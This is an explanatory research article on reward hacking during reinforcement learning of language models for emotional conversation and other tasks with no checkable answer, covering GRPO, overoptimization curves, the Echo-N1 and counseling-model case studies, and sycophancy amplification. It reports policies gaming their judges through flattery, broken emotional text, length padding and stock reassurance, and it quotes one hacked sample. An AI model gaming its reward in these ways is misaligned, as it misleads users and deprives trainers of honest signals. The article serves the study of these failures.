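# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning for emotional conversation and other tasks without a checkable answer

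## What are reward hacking and non-verifiable tasks?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its outputs and making the kinds of output that score well more likely. The score is called the reward. Developers apply this method to language models that have already learned to imitate text, to push their replies toward qualities that imitation alone does not produce. In a non-verifiable task, no program or answer key can settle whether an output is good. Consoling somebody is such a task, unlike solving an equation, where a program can check the solution. The reward for a non-verifiable task has to come from a stand-in measure, and a model can learn to score higher on that measure without getting better at what its designers wanted, which is called reward hacking.

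Reward hacking is older than language models. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a program that played a boat-racing game by circling to collect power-ups instead of following the course. Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

### One step of training

Suppose a user writes that their colleagues dismissed an idea they proposed at work. The language model in training (the policy) writes four replies. The first is sympathetic, acknowledging the hurt and asking how the meeting felt. The second is practical, asking what the objections were and offering to rework the pitch. The third is flattering, calling the idea brilliant and the colleagues short-sighted. The fourth is a platitude about how meetings can be hard. A judge, meaning any model that scores the policy's replies,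 gives them 6, 4, 8 and 2 points respectively.

The policy then moves toward the replies that beat the group's average and away from those that fell short of it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, computes an "advantage" for each reply:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reply's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the rewards of the whole group. The invented scores above have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, so the flattering reply gets an advantage of +1.34, the sympathetic one +0.45, the practical one −0.45 and the platitude −1.34. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a reply receives that reply's advantage. If the flattering reply also contained a sentence of sensible advice, each token of the advice would get the same +1.34 as the praise.

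Two techniques limit how much the policy changes. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced clipping, which takes the ratio of each token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow range around 1. The second technique is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over replies has moved from that of a reference model. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method, differs from GRPO mainly in its baseline. PPO trains an additional model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, while GRPO uses the group's average reward.

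Under this formula, a poor reply gets a positive advantage whenever the other replies in its group are worse. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences between scores. Had the judge given 5.06, 5.04, 5.08 and 5.02, the advantages would have been the same. A judge that favors flattery slightly but consistently can therefore influence the policy as much as one that favors it strongly.

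### Proxy reward and intended objective

The intended objective is what the designers want, which here is a reply that helps this user in this situation. The proxy reward is the score the policy trains on. Reward hacking means that the proxy reward rises while the intended objective stalls or falls. If the judge in the example keeps its preference, the policy may learn to call every idea brilliant. The average score would then rise, but a user with a weak proposal would take it back to the same colleagues unimproved. Agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or of the user's interest is called sycophancy.

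Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. If J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the average rewards that a policy π earns under two reward functions, the functions are hackable when there are policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′). Switching from π to π′ then raises the average reward under the first function and lowers it under the second. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it never gives a worse result a higher reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a clean attic a higher reward than a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

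Skalse and colleagues then prove a stronger result about the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random. Over this set, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank every policy alike or when one of them is constant and so gives no training signal. This is because a policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. When two linear functions point in different directions, some change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is strict. The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it, and non-trivial unhackable pairs do exist for any finite set of policies.

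*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, in which a policy is hacking only when its true reward drops below that of the base policy it is compared with. A model that first became much better at comforting people and then lost half the gain would not qualify. The wider definition counts that loss as hacking, which seems right for anyone deciding when to stop a training run.

### The curve that rises and falls

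Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect carefully at a time when most evidence for it was anecdotal. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They held back a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy with PPO against one of the small models. In other runs, they sampled n replies and kept the one the small model scored highest, a method known as best-of-n.

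The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, peaked, and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and on its training data. The best-of-n curve is a parabola: it peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly improved on chance. A larger policy did not overoptimise more than a smaller one. Nor did a KL penalty buy a better gold score at a given distance; it worked like stopping early.

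If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimising it would partly select for lucky noise, but the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. Because the gold score eventually fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or some other mechanism is at work. A judge that errs at random is therefore a much milder problem than one whose errors the policy can learn to exploit.

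The same pattern appears with models newer than those of 2022. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with gpt-oss-120b, a far more capable open-weight model, as the gold judge. Policies trained against smaller judges that gave a score without reasoning first mostly reached the maximum of 9 points from those judges, while their scores from the gold judge fell. A larger training judge delayed the decline but did not prevent it. In both experiments, the gold judge labels the examples from which the smaller judges learn, but it gives the policy no reward during training. Its scores for the policy's replies are used to measure hacking. Because the gold judge is itself a model, its scores are not ground truth, and a policy could in principle fool it too.

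More recent theory ties the height of the curve to the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain over the starting policy is roughly σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)}), where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of the true reward. The smaller of K and log(pM) sets the limit, so optimising beyond K ≈ log(pM) risks fitting the proxy's mistakes. Doubling the limit set by the data requires raising pM to its fourth power. The derivation treats the rewards of different replies as independent Gaussian draws, which real replies are not, but the formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons (R² of 97 to 99 percent).

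### From a checkable answer to a comforting one

Tasks differ in how much of the intended objective a program can check. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known result or run tests on a code patch. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reserves the term "verifiable reward" for a signal decided by a program rather than by a person or another neural network. The main difficulty in such tasks is finding a correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a checker's reward is less noisy than a model of human preferences, but that correct answers may be rare and the checker captures only a narrow notion of quality. For example, a test suite doesn't measure whether the code is readable.

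The boundary between verifiable and non-verifiable tasks is not sharp. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open language model, describes rule-based programs that check logic, code and instruction following. A model checks science and mathematics answers, and it beat a simple mathematical matching program by 2.0 percent on average. A language model also scores search tasks by matching the entities in the answer. The reward comes from a model that compares two replies on their merits only when a task has no checkable answer.

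Writing, advice and comfort are non-verifiable for somewhat different reasons. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), writing can't be graded by simple matching because its quality is subjective or because it must meet several requirements at once, and acceptable answers to an open-ended question are too diverse to match against a key. Advice has an outcome of sorts (the idea may get a hearing at the next meeting), but it comes weeks later and has many causes. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that models optimised for open-ended writing without a checker tend to produce fluent text of low quality.

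*Where and What to Reward* (2026) offers little evidence that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones, so training on checkable tasks may not avoid the problem. When a program supplied the reward, the quality of open-ended replies stayed low whatever prompts the experimenters used. With a reward model, the score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, was 34.3 after training on mathematics prompts and 61.2 after training on chat prompts. A language model grades that benchmark, so the higher score is itself only a proxy for quality.

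Whether a reply is comforting depends on the person who receives it. The sympathetic reply about the dismissed idea, which names the hurt and asks how the meeting felt, may be just what an expressive user hoped for, but a guarded user who mentioned the meeting in passing may find it presumptuous. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025), a training report on a companion chatbot, makes this point about avoidant users. It adds that one person's needs also change, so someone who claims to like enthusiastic replies may want calm, practical help in a bad week. The report also questions whether outside annotators can solve the problem, since they drift toward what they themselves would like to hear. If the expressive user would give the reply 9 points and the guarded user 3, a judge that has learned the average gives it 6, which is wrong for both users.

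### Where the reward comes from instead

Developers can use several stand-ins. A scalar reward model outputs a single number for a reply, without reasons. Developers usually train it on pairs of replies labeled with the one people preferred, using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring reply i to reply j is 1/(1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))), where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the replies' scores. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73 percent. A generative reward model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. For example, it might write that the user complained about the colleagues and never asked for a new pitch. Developers can also prompt an existing language model to judge replies without training it to do so.

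A rubric replaces the overall impression with a list of written, weighted criteria, such as "acknowledges the dismissal" and "does not run down the colleagues", and a model called a verifier checks the reply against each one. A reference answer is a fixed reply to the same prompt, which the policy's reply must beat to earn reward. A user simulator is a language model that plays the person with the dismissed idea and reports how each reply would make that person feel. Real users can also rate the replies they get, though their ratings show whether they liked a reply and may not show whether it helped them.

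### Three meanings of "precise"

Zhang and colleagues write that non-verifiable problems call for "a robust and precise reward system" that resists hacking and gives signals that stay close to the aims of training. "Precise" can mean at least three things here, and a reward may be precise in one sense but not the others.

Judge quality can mean accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is how often the judge picks the same winner as people, or as a gold judge, in pairs it did not see in training. This measure is popular because it is easy to compute. But the held-out pairs usually resemble the judge's training data, and the policy's outputs may not. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that as the policy changes, the reward model has to extrapolate to text unlike anything it learned from. Liu and colleagues found that agreement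 on held-out data did not accurately reflect how well their judges worked in training.

Precision can also mean how fine the scoring scale is. If a judge gives whole points from 0 to 9 and all four replies about the dismissed idea get a 6, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Liu and colleagues therefore used the expected score. For example, a judge that puts 60 percent of its probability on 6 and 40 percent on 7 gives a score of 6.4. This separates the replies, but the differences may reflect something like length rather than comfort. A coarser scale can also work better. For search tasks, *Step 3.5 Flash* replaced a scale that had an intermediate grade with a two-value scale, because the intermediate grade often disagreed with experts, and training converged faster.

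In the most demanding sense, a precise reward signal keeps tracking the intended objective while the policy is being optimized against it. The reward rises only when the objective rises, including on the unusual replies that training produces. Skalse and colleagues proved that no useful proxy can guarantee this for every possible policy unless it ranks all policies exactly as the intended objective does. Proxies can still differ in how far a policy can change before the proxy and the objective diverge. Later sections examine which of these properties (accuracy, fineness or a lasting tie to the objective) affects hacking.

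## What does reward hacking look like in training for emotional conversation?

Zhang and colleagues, who trained the companion chatbot Echo-N1 at the start-up NatureSelect, give the most detailed account of reward hacking in emotional conversation. They describe three failures, each with a different judge. They started from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model with 32 billion parameters, and first fine-tuned it to imitate example conversations. Some of these came from pairs of annotators who chatted with each other over four or five days. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on conversations that called for empathy and on everyday chit-chat.

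The reward had two parts. For empathy, a generative reward model gave a point if it rated the policy's reply above a reference answer. For human-likeness, a second judge gave a point if it classified the reply as written by a person rather than a machine. Zhang and colleagues write the total as the sum of the two, but their description of the data assigns the empathy reward to the empathetic conversations and the human-likeness reward to the chit-chat. Either way, the policy wrote a single reply to a fixed conversation history, so a hack that takes several turns to develop, such as offering the same comfort whenever the user returns to a problem, could not appear.

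### A judge that mistook broken text for emotion

Zhang and colleagues first used an existing general-purpose model as the human-likeness judge. They prompted it to look for disjointed sentences, exaggerated emotion, formulaic phrases and abrupt changes of tone, and to answer "Human" or "AI" with a confidence from 0 to 100. During training the reward kept rising, while the policy produced strange outputs that the judge wrongly classified as human.

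The appendix to their report prints a translated sample that is full of affection but has hardly any content. It opens with two questions about "secular morality" and a claim not to understand it. A long string of short clauses then describes the user as free, loved, brave, fearless and the hero in the speaker's heart. The passage ends with "you, my hero, you, my light, you, you, you."

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, classified this text as human-written with a confidence of 95. In its explanation, it noted the repetition and the fragmented ending but treated both as signs of a person overcome by feeling, because AI text tends to be neat and polished. The prompt had given it the opposite rule, that logical breaks point to a machine. Gemini made this mistake despite writing out its reasoning, which made the wrong answer sound considered.

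A judge that treats polished writing as a sign of a machine rewards a policy for breaking up its sentences, and the policy can learn to do this far more than any person would. Zhang and colleagues collected the hacked outputs as a test set and describe them as trivial for humans to recognize. Three leading models, including Gemini, each judged fewer than a third of them correctly. Low scores were likely because the samples were chosen for having already fooled a judge, but the same models also performed at about chance on ordinary samples.

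### Natural replies that ignored the user

The next step was a purpose-built judge. Its first version was trained on isolated utterances, labeled "human" if they came from annotators and "machine" if they came from language models. It did well on test samples, but using it in reinforcement learning led to what Zhang and colleagues call severe reward hacking. The policy's replies sounded natural but did not follow the logic of the conversation.

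This happened because the judge was given only the reply, so the reward could not depend on what the user had written. An invented reply such as "ugh, some days just suck, hang in there" would earn the same reward whether the user's colleagues had dismissed an idea or the user had just got engaged. Responding to the details of the message therefore doesn't raise the reward, and lowers it if the reply sounds less casual as a result.

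Zhang and colleagues fixed the judge by changing its training data in two ways. They took human-written conversations and replaced the last reply in some of them with one from a language model, so the judge saw replies in context and could learn whether a reply fitted what came before it. They also swapped the final user messages of two conversations while leaving the replies in place, so a reply about a meeting might follow a message about a sick cat. Each reply reads as naturally as before, so the judge has to compare it with the user's message to detect the mismatch. The report doesn't state which label the swapped conversations carried, but they can only teach coherence if the judge learns to score them lower.

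The team considered only the judge with context usable for reinforcement learning, even though it recognized far fewer of the saved hacked outputs than the judge without context. They based this choice on how the policy behaved in training. They print no sample replies or training curve for this failure, so readers can check the mechanism but not how severe the problem was.

### Replies that grew to the maximum length

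The third failure concerned empathy. To compare their generative judge with a scalar reward model, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned WorldPM-72B on the same pairs of replies. On held-out pairs, WorldPM picked the preferred reply slightly more often than the generative judge did. But when it supplied the reward, the policy's replies grew within a few training steps until they reached the maximum length, whatever their quality. This happened with both GRPO and its variant DAPO.

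The bias came from how the team built the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote five replies to each conversation, graded them from 1 to 5, and reworked the weaker ones into a "golden" reply. Each pair consisted of a golden reply, marked as preferred, and a lower-graded one. Golden replies were usually longer. A manual check confirmed that longer replies in this data were often better, but WorldPM learned to treat length as the main sign of quality.

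The Bradley–Terry model makes this easy because each training pair records only which reply won, not why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model adds 0.02 points for every word. A reply 50 words longer than the other then leads by one point and wins about 73 percent of the time, which may fit the training pairs quite well. But a policy can write 1,000 extra words and gain 20 points, more than it could gain through tact or warmth. A real reward model's score need not rise linearly with length, but WorldPM's evidently did not start falling before the length limit.

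In the WorldPM run, reward and response length rose as the policy's entropy began to rise. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so it rises when the policy tries more varied text and falls when it settles on something. When entropy peaked and started to fall, the reward was approaching its maximum. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy was heading toward the hack from the beginning. Without the length curve, the run would have looked like a success, in which the policy explored, found something that worked and kept to it.

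With the generative empathy judge, entropy also rose and fell, but the reward grew steadily without a jump. The team takes this as evidence that generative judges are more robust. But the team paired this judge with the human-likeness judge, which may well penalize replies of maximum length. If the WorldPM run lacked that second reward, that could explain part of the difference. The reference answer and the all-or-nothing reward may also have helped, since both delayed hacking when the team tried them with WorldPM. Steady growth also does not rule out hacking, because a policy can exploit a judge gradually.

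Reward hacking also occurred when the empathy judge itself was trained by reinforcement learning to pick the better of two replies. When the reward depended only on the verdict, it soon leveled off, and the judge's accuracy on held-out comparisons then fell. Manual inspection found stylistic tricks and fragile logic. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score between 0 and 1 for its reasoning. Lucky guesses with poor reasoning then received little reward, and a wrong verdict received none, however good its reasoning. With this change, held-out accuracy kept improving.

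Longer answers can also earn more reward when a task has an answer key. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names the emotions a person shows. Its metric ignored synonyms, so redundant words brought no penalty, and each extra word raised the chance of a match with the key. The model produced long lists of emotion words. One remedy multiplies the reward by the length of the key divided by the length of the answer whenever the answer is longer, so an answer of twelve words against a key of four keeps a third of the reward.

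### How well the tests support the Echo-N1 account

NatureSelect reports here on its own product, mostly with private test sets. In one private test, models wrote the sixteenth turn of a conversation, and Echo-N1's reply beat the original Qwen3-32B's in 79.9 percent of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the core judge for this test. It had also written the graded replies used to train the empathy judge and the reference answers that the policy had to beat in training. A policy that had learned to match Gemini's preferences would do well in both training and the test, whether or not users shared those preferences.

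Zhang and colleagues also noticed that models could exploit the fifteen human-written turns before the test reply by copying their style, so they added 30 simulated conversations that started without that history. Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 of them and the original model in none. Gemini scored these too, but a panel of four models from different companies also reviewed the transcripts and gave Echo-N1 an average of 75 points out of 100, against 52 for the original. The panel's scores make it less likely that Echo-N1's gains were due only to how Gemini scores replies, though every judge on the panel was still a language model.

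The training curves appear to come from single runs, with no repeats to show how much the timing varies by chance. This matters less for the growth in length, which appeared under two training algorithms and which the team traced to the data. The comparison between judges is less reliable, because one smooth curve may be partly due to luck.

### A rising score and worse counseling

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) tracks the rise and fall more closely. The team trained a counseling model at the health company Sword Health to read a conversation with a patient and write the next reply. The reward came from a scalar reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The team measured quality independently of the reward with MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support conversations.

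Over 200 training steps, the reward-model score kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The peak is the best of several noisy measurements, so the true fall is probably a little smaller. Clinical accuracy fell only slightly, from 3.66 at the peak to an average of 3.54 late in training, but the score for communication quality specific to AI systems fell much more, from 3.29 to 2.52.

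The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent. Opening with "Okay" was one of the undesirable habits that a language model had listed during a parallel run, and another was combining several questions into one. By the end, over 90 percent of the policy's replies showed at least one habit on the list. Replies averaged more than four such habits, almost three times as many as at the start.

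None of this is necessarily harmful in a single reply. As Baldo and colleagues point out, starting a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when most replies start that way. A judge that scores one reply at a time cannot detect this repetition. The way the policy learns probably adds to the problem. If a judge gives slightly higher scores to a certain opening, training reinforces that opening in every conversation, whereas it reinforces a remark about one patient's situation only where the remark fits.

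The counseling data and the reward model are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat this run. But the same team trained another model to write short stories, using published prompts and a published reward model. As the reward rose, that model's benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8, and by the end almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Repeated patterns also spread to the reasoning that the policy wrote before its replies, even though the reward model did not score that reasoning.

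### Stock reassurance and repeated comfort

Training can favor phrases that suit every distressed user, just as it can favor openings that suit every conversation. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model at Tencent, using a simulated user's emotion score as the reward. One version had to write out a plan before each reply. Versions without this step tended to settle on safe, generic lines such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". Such a line is kind to the user whose colleagues dismissed an idea, but it shows no understanding of what happened.

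The simulated user nevertheless rated these versions far above the original model. The score rose from 13.3 to 61.7 with PPO and to 68.3 with GRPO, compared with 79.2 and 72.0 for the versions that planned. Wang and colleagues don't classify the stock phrases as reward hacking. They argue that their models learned real empathy, partly on the grounds that the gains did not depend on longer replies. With PPO, the planning version's replies started out shorter than those of the version without planning, and grew longer only after its score had pulled ahead. This rules out the failure that WorldPM caused, but not reward hacking through stock reassurance, which is short.

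Repetition can also increase as training goes on. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PEER*, trained a model to analyze the conversation, infer the user's emotional state and choose a support strategy before replying. In the later stages of reinforcement learning, its replies became increasingly repetitive. Their countermeasure lowers the reward r of a reply that resembles others:

r̃ = r / ((1 + τ·s_hi)(1 + τ·s_in))

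Here s_in is the reply's average similarity to the other replies in its group, and s_hi is its average similarity to the earlier utterances in the conversation. The factor τ depends on the average length of the group's replies. It is close to 0 when they are very short, so that a plain "hello" is not penalized, and close to 1 when they are longer. If τ is 1 and both similarities are 0.6, a reply with the full 3 points keeps about 1.17. If both similarities are 0.3, it keeps about 1.78, so the more distinctive of two equally good replies now scores higher.

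On ESC-Eval, a benchmark in which two language models grade simulated support conversations, the model's diversity score was 62.61 before reinforcement learning, 67.87 after reinforcement learning without this formula, and 78.45 with it. Training therefore made replies more varied by this measure, even without the formula. The evidence that training amplified repetition comes from what Wang and colleagues observed late in the run, so diversity may have risen first and then declined. The formula also came with a lower safety score, 91.64 instead of 96.28.

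Similarity scores of this kind may miss replies that keep using the same tactics, such as validating a feeling, asking a question or giving advice. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences of supportive replies into ten such tactics. The probability that a tactic used in one turn reappeared in the next was 0.27 for human supporters and 0.50 to 0.56 for three language models. A standard measure of similarity in meaning hardly distinguished the two groups. The models were also less likely than people to ask questions, and they gave advice in 64 to 89 percent of their turns. A user who talks about the dismissed idea for half an hour might keep getting the same advice in different words.

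The three models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat) are old, and the comparison covers finished models, so it cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the habit. But it suggests that the habit matters to users, who were somewhat less willing to return to a supporter that repeated its tactics (a correlation of −0.29). Rewarding the empathy of each reply does not discourage repetition, because a tactic that scores well once can score well in every turn. Zhan and colleagues therefore added a reward for using a different mix of tactics from the previous turn. They tied it to the empathy score because a policy could otherwise earn the new reward by switching tactics at random. In a 4-billion-parameter model, this reduced the repetition of tactics by 26.3 percent, and a judging model rated the replies as more empathetic than before.

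## Why is it harder to detect and prevent when no answer can be checked?

Some hacks are obvious to anyone who reads the replies, such as a wall of broken clauses or an opening "Okay" that recurs in most conversations. Others are less conspicuous, and four things make them harder to find and remove when a task has no checkable answer. First, the trainer has no easy, independent check to compare the reward with. Second, people want different things from a comforting reply and often cannot say what they need, so their labels conflict. Third, the hack resembles the goal, as flattery resembles warmth and agreement resembles validation. Fourth, the model that evaluates the result often misses the same flaws as the judge used in training.

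### Nothing to compare the reward with

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

J = r_true + B + ε

Here r_true is the real quality of the reply, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and ε is noise. Hacking raises B but not r_true, and a trainer sees only J. A one-point rise in J looks the same on the reward curve whether the replies improved by one point or became half a point worse while flattery added 1.5 points.

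When a task has a checkable answer, reward hacking can be measured directly. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses Countdown-Code, a programming task in which the model can manipulate its own evaluation. The experimenters compute both the true reward and the reward used in training, and define hacking as the gap between them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds loopholes to existing tasks so that a program can record with certainty whether a model uses one.

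In mathematics, too, rewards can become less accurate without an independent check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In some of them, researchers trained a model without an answer key and rewarded it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. In one such run, about four in five rewards were correct at first, but fewer than half were correct some 260 steps later, even though the proxy reward kept rising. The researchers could detect this only because the problems had known answers. A little outside checking fixed most of the problem. When a proof checker had to approve the majority answer, three models did about as well across nine benchmarks as after training on the true answers (35.40 against 35.56 in one comparison). In another study, labels for a fifth of the problems prevented collapse, provided the experimenters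 chose those problems deliberately rather than at random.

For comfort, the nearest equivalent is to read the replies or ask the users, which is slow and often inconclusive, so researchers use a gold judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a gold judge, which is a stronger model from a different family, and treats a widening gap between the two score curves as the sign of hacking. A fixed bias in either judge doesn't affect this method, because a gold judge that is always one point too generous raises its whole curve by one point and leaves the slope unchanged. But if both judges share a bias that the policy learns to exploit, both curves rise together and the gap may not reveal the hacking.

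Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by adding a known bias to the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the total reward rose while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell. The hacking began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478, so a short trial run could easily have missed it. However, the ordinary judge is a language model with its own biases, and the experiment could not detect any hacking of those.

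### Labels that conflict

Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward built on people's descriptions of their own preferences will systematically credit replies that do not meet their needs at that moment. Even honest ratings cause problems when a judge has to average them.

In an invented example with equal numbers of expressive and guarded users, an expressive style is worth +2 points to an expressive user and −2 to a guarded one. Flattery adds 0.3 points for both.

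| Reply | Expressive user | Guarded user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive, with flattery | 2.3 | −1.7 | 0.3 |
| Expressive, no flattery | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Plain, with flattery | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Plain, no flattery | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every user cares far more about style than flattery, but expressive and guarded users' opposing style preferences cancel out in the average. The same would happen in a reward model trained on comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when two replies differ only in style, 88 percent of expressive users and 12 percent of guarded users choose the expressive one. The labels split evenly, so the reward model learns to give style no weight. When two replies differ only in flattery, 57 percent of both groups choose the flattering one, so the model learns a small, consistent preference for flattery.

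GRPO then amplifies this small preference because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If the policy writes these four replies and a judge scores them by the average, the standard deviation is only 0.15, so both flattering replies get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1, a difference of 2. If the judge knew the user was expressive, the standard deviation would be about 1.01. Style would then shift the advantage by almost 2, and flattery would shift it by only 0.3.

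If there were more expressive users than guarded ones, their style preferences would not fully cancel, and the averaged labels would still somewhat favor the expressive style. Anything both groups value also survives the averaging, including flattery and a correct grasp of what the user said. The reward for flattery was already there, and conflicting labels remove the stronger signals that would have competed with it.

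A judge can recover some of the lost signal by inferring what kind of user it is dealing with. Zhang and colleagues designed their empathy judge to infer a profile from the earlier messages and decide whether the reply suits that person. The conversations' original annotators verified the inferred preferences in the training data. This is a reasonable answer to the averaging problem, but an inference from a few messages may be wrong, and the trainer again has nothing to check it against.

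*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes another difference between tasks with and without a checkable answer. If a unit test or proof checker systematically gives more reward to undesirable outputs, it was badly specified, and a correct specification would remove the bias. A reward model trained on human preferences is supposed to reproduce what raters like. If raters like agreement, a reward model that favors agreement has learned its task well, and a developer looking for a bug will not find one.

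### Hacks that resemble the goal

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a false belief the user has expressed or implied. They note that other researchers also count emotional validation, avoidance of pushback and acceptance of the user's framing. A good first reply to the user whose colleagues dismissed an idea might well do all three. Such a reply is sycophantic if the validation is undeserved or unhelpful, which can't be judged from the wording alone.

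Their analysis explains how training amplifies the resemblance. Suppose that a share p of the policy's replies agrees with the user, and that agreeing replies earn Δ more reward than corrective ones. For the ideal policy that maximizes reward under a KL penalty, the share becomes

p′ = p·exp(βΔ) / (p·exp(βΔ) + 1 − p)

where β stands for the strength of the optimization. This is a simplified case of their result, in which all agreeing replies earn the same reward and so do all corrective ones. With an invented starting share of 40 percent and a reward gap of 0.3, agreement rises to 47 percent at β = 1, 75 percent at β = 5 and 93 percent at β = 10. The formula makes no distinction between agreement that earned its extra reward by helping and agreement that merely pleased the rater. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found such reward gaps to be common, and the gaps changed the model's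 behavior in every configuration. A policy that almost never agrees has little agreement to amplify, but a model that has learned to comfort people agrees with them often.

They also derive the smallest correction to the reward that keeps sycophancy from increasing, which is a penalty on agreement. This works when someone knows that the user's belief is false. But nobody who reads the conversation about the dismissed idea knows whether the colleagues were short-sighted, and penalizing all agreement would also penalize deserved validation.

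*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a theoretical preprint, goes too far in claiming that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. It argues that a choice between two replies does not record whether the winner was better or only more agreeable. But raters could compare replies that differ only in how far they agree, which would at least measure the preference for agreement, and the correction by Shapira and colleagues shows that a known bias need not grow. The difficulty in emotional conversation is deciding how much of that preference is a bias.

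A hack may also start sooner when it resembles the goal. Wang and colleagues measured how closely each planted feature was associated with good work during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. They used an odds ratio, which divides the odds that a successful reply contains the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. On health questions, phrases of blessing had a ratio of 1.02, and the policy began to exploit them at step 68. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.57, and the policy didn't begin to exploit it until step 460. On instruction-following tasks, features with higher ratios were again exploited sooner, from step 116 for favored words (1.09) to step 478 for self-praise (0.53).

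The proposed explanation is that a feature found in good replies becomes more likely whenever training reinforces those replies, even before the policy has exploited the bonus. Six runs of one small model are weak evidence for a general rule, but if the rule holds, flattery in emotional conversation is close to the worst case, because replies that really do comfort often include kind words about the user.

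### Evaluators with the same blind spots

A gold judge helps only where it disagrees with the training judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine leading judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. If every pair of judges were equally correlated, the usual formula for the number of independent votes, 9/(1 + 8ρ), would put the correlation ρ between their errors at about 0.44.

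Using judges from different companies and requiring them all to agree is a partial defense. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a reply with meeting a criterion only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agree, so a mistaken credit requires all three to make the same mistake. Measured against human graders, the three models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights each category equally. Human graders agree with one another at roughly the same level. But those graders were judging answers in medicine and science, so the result is weak evidence that the models can judge comfort, where human graders would disagree more.

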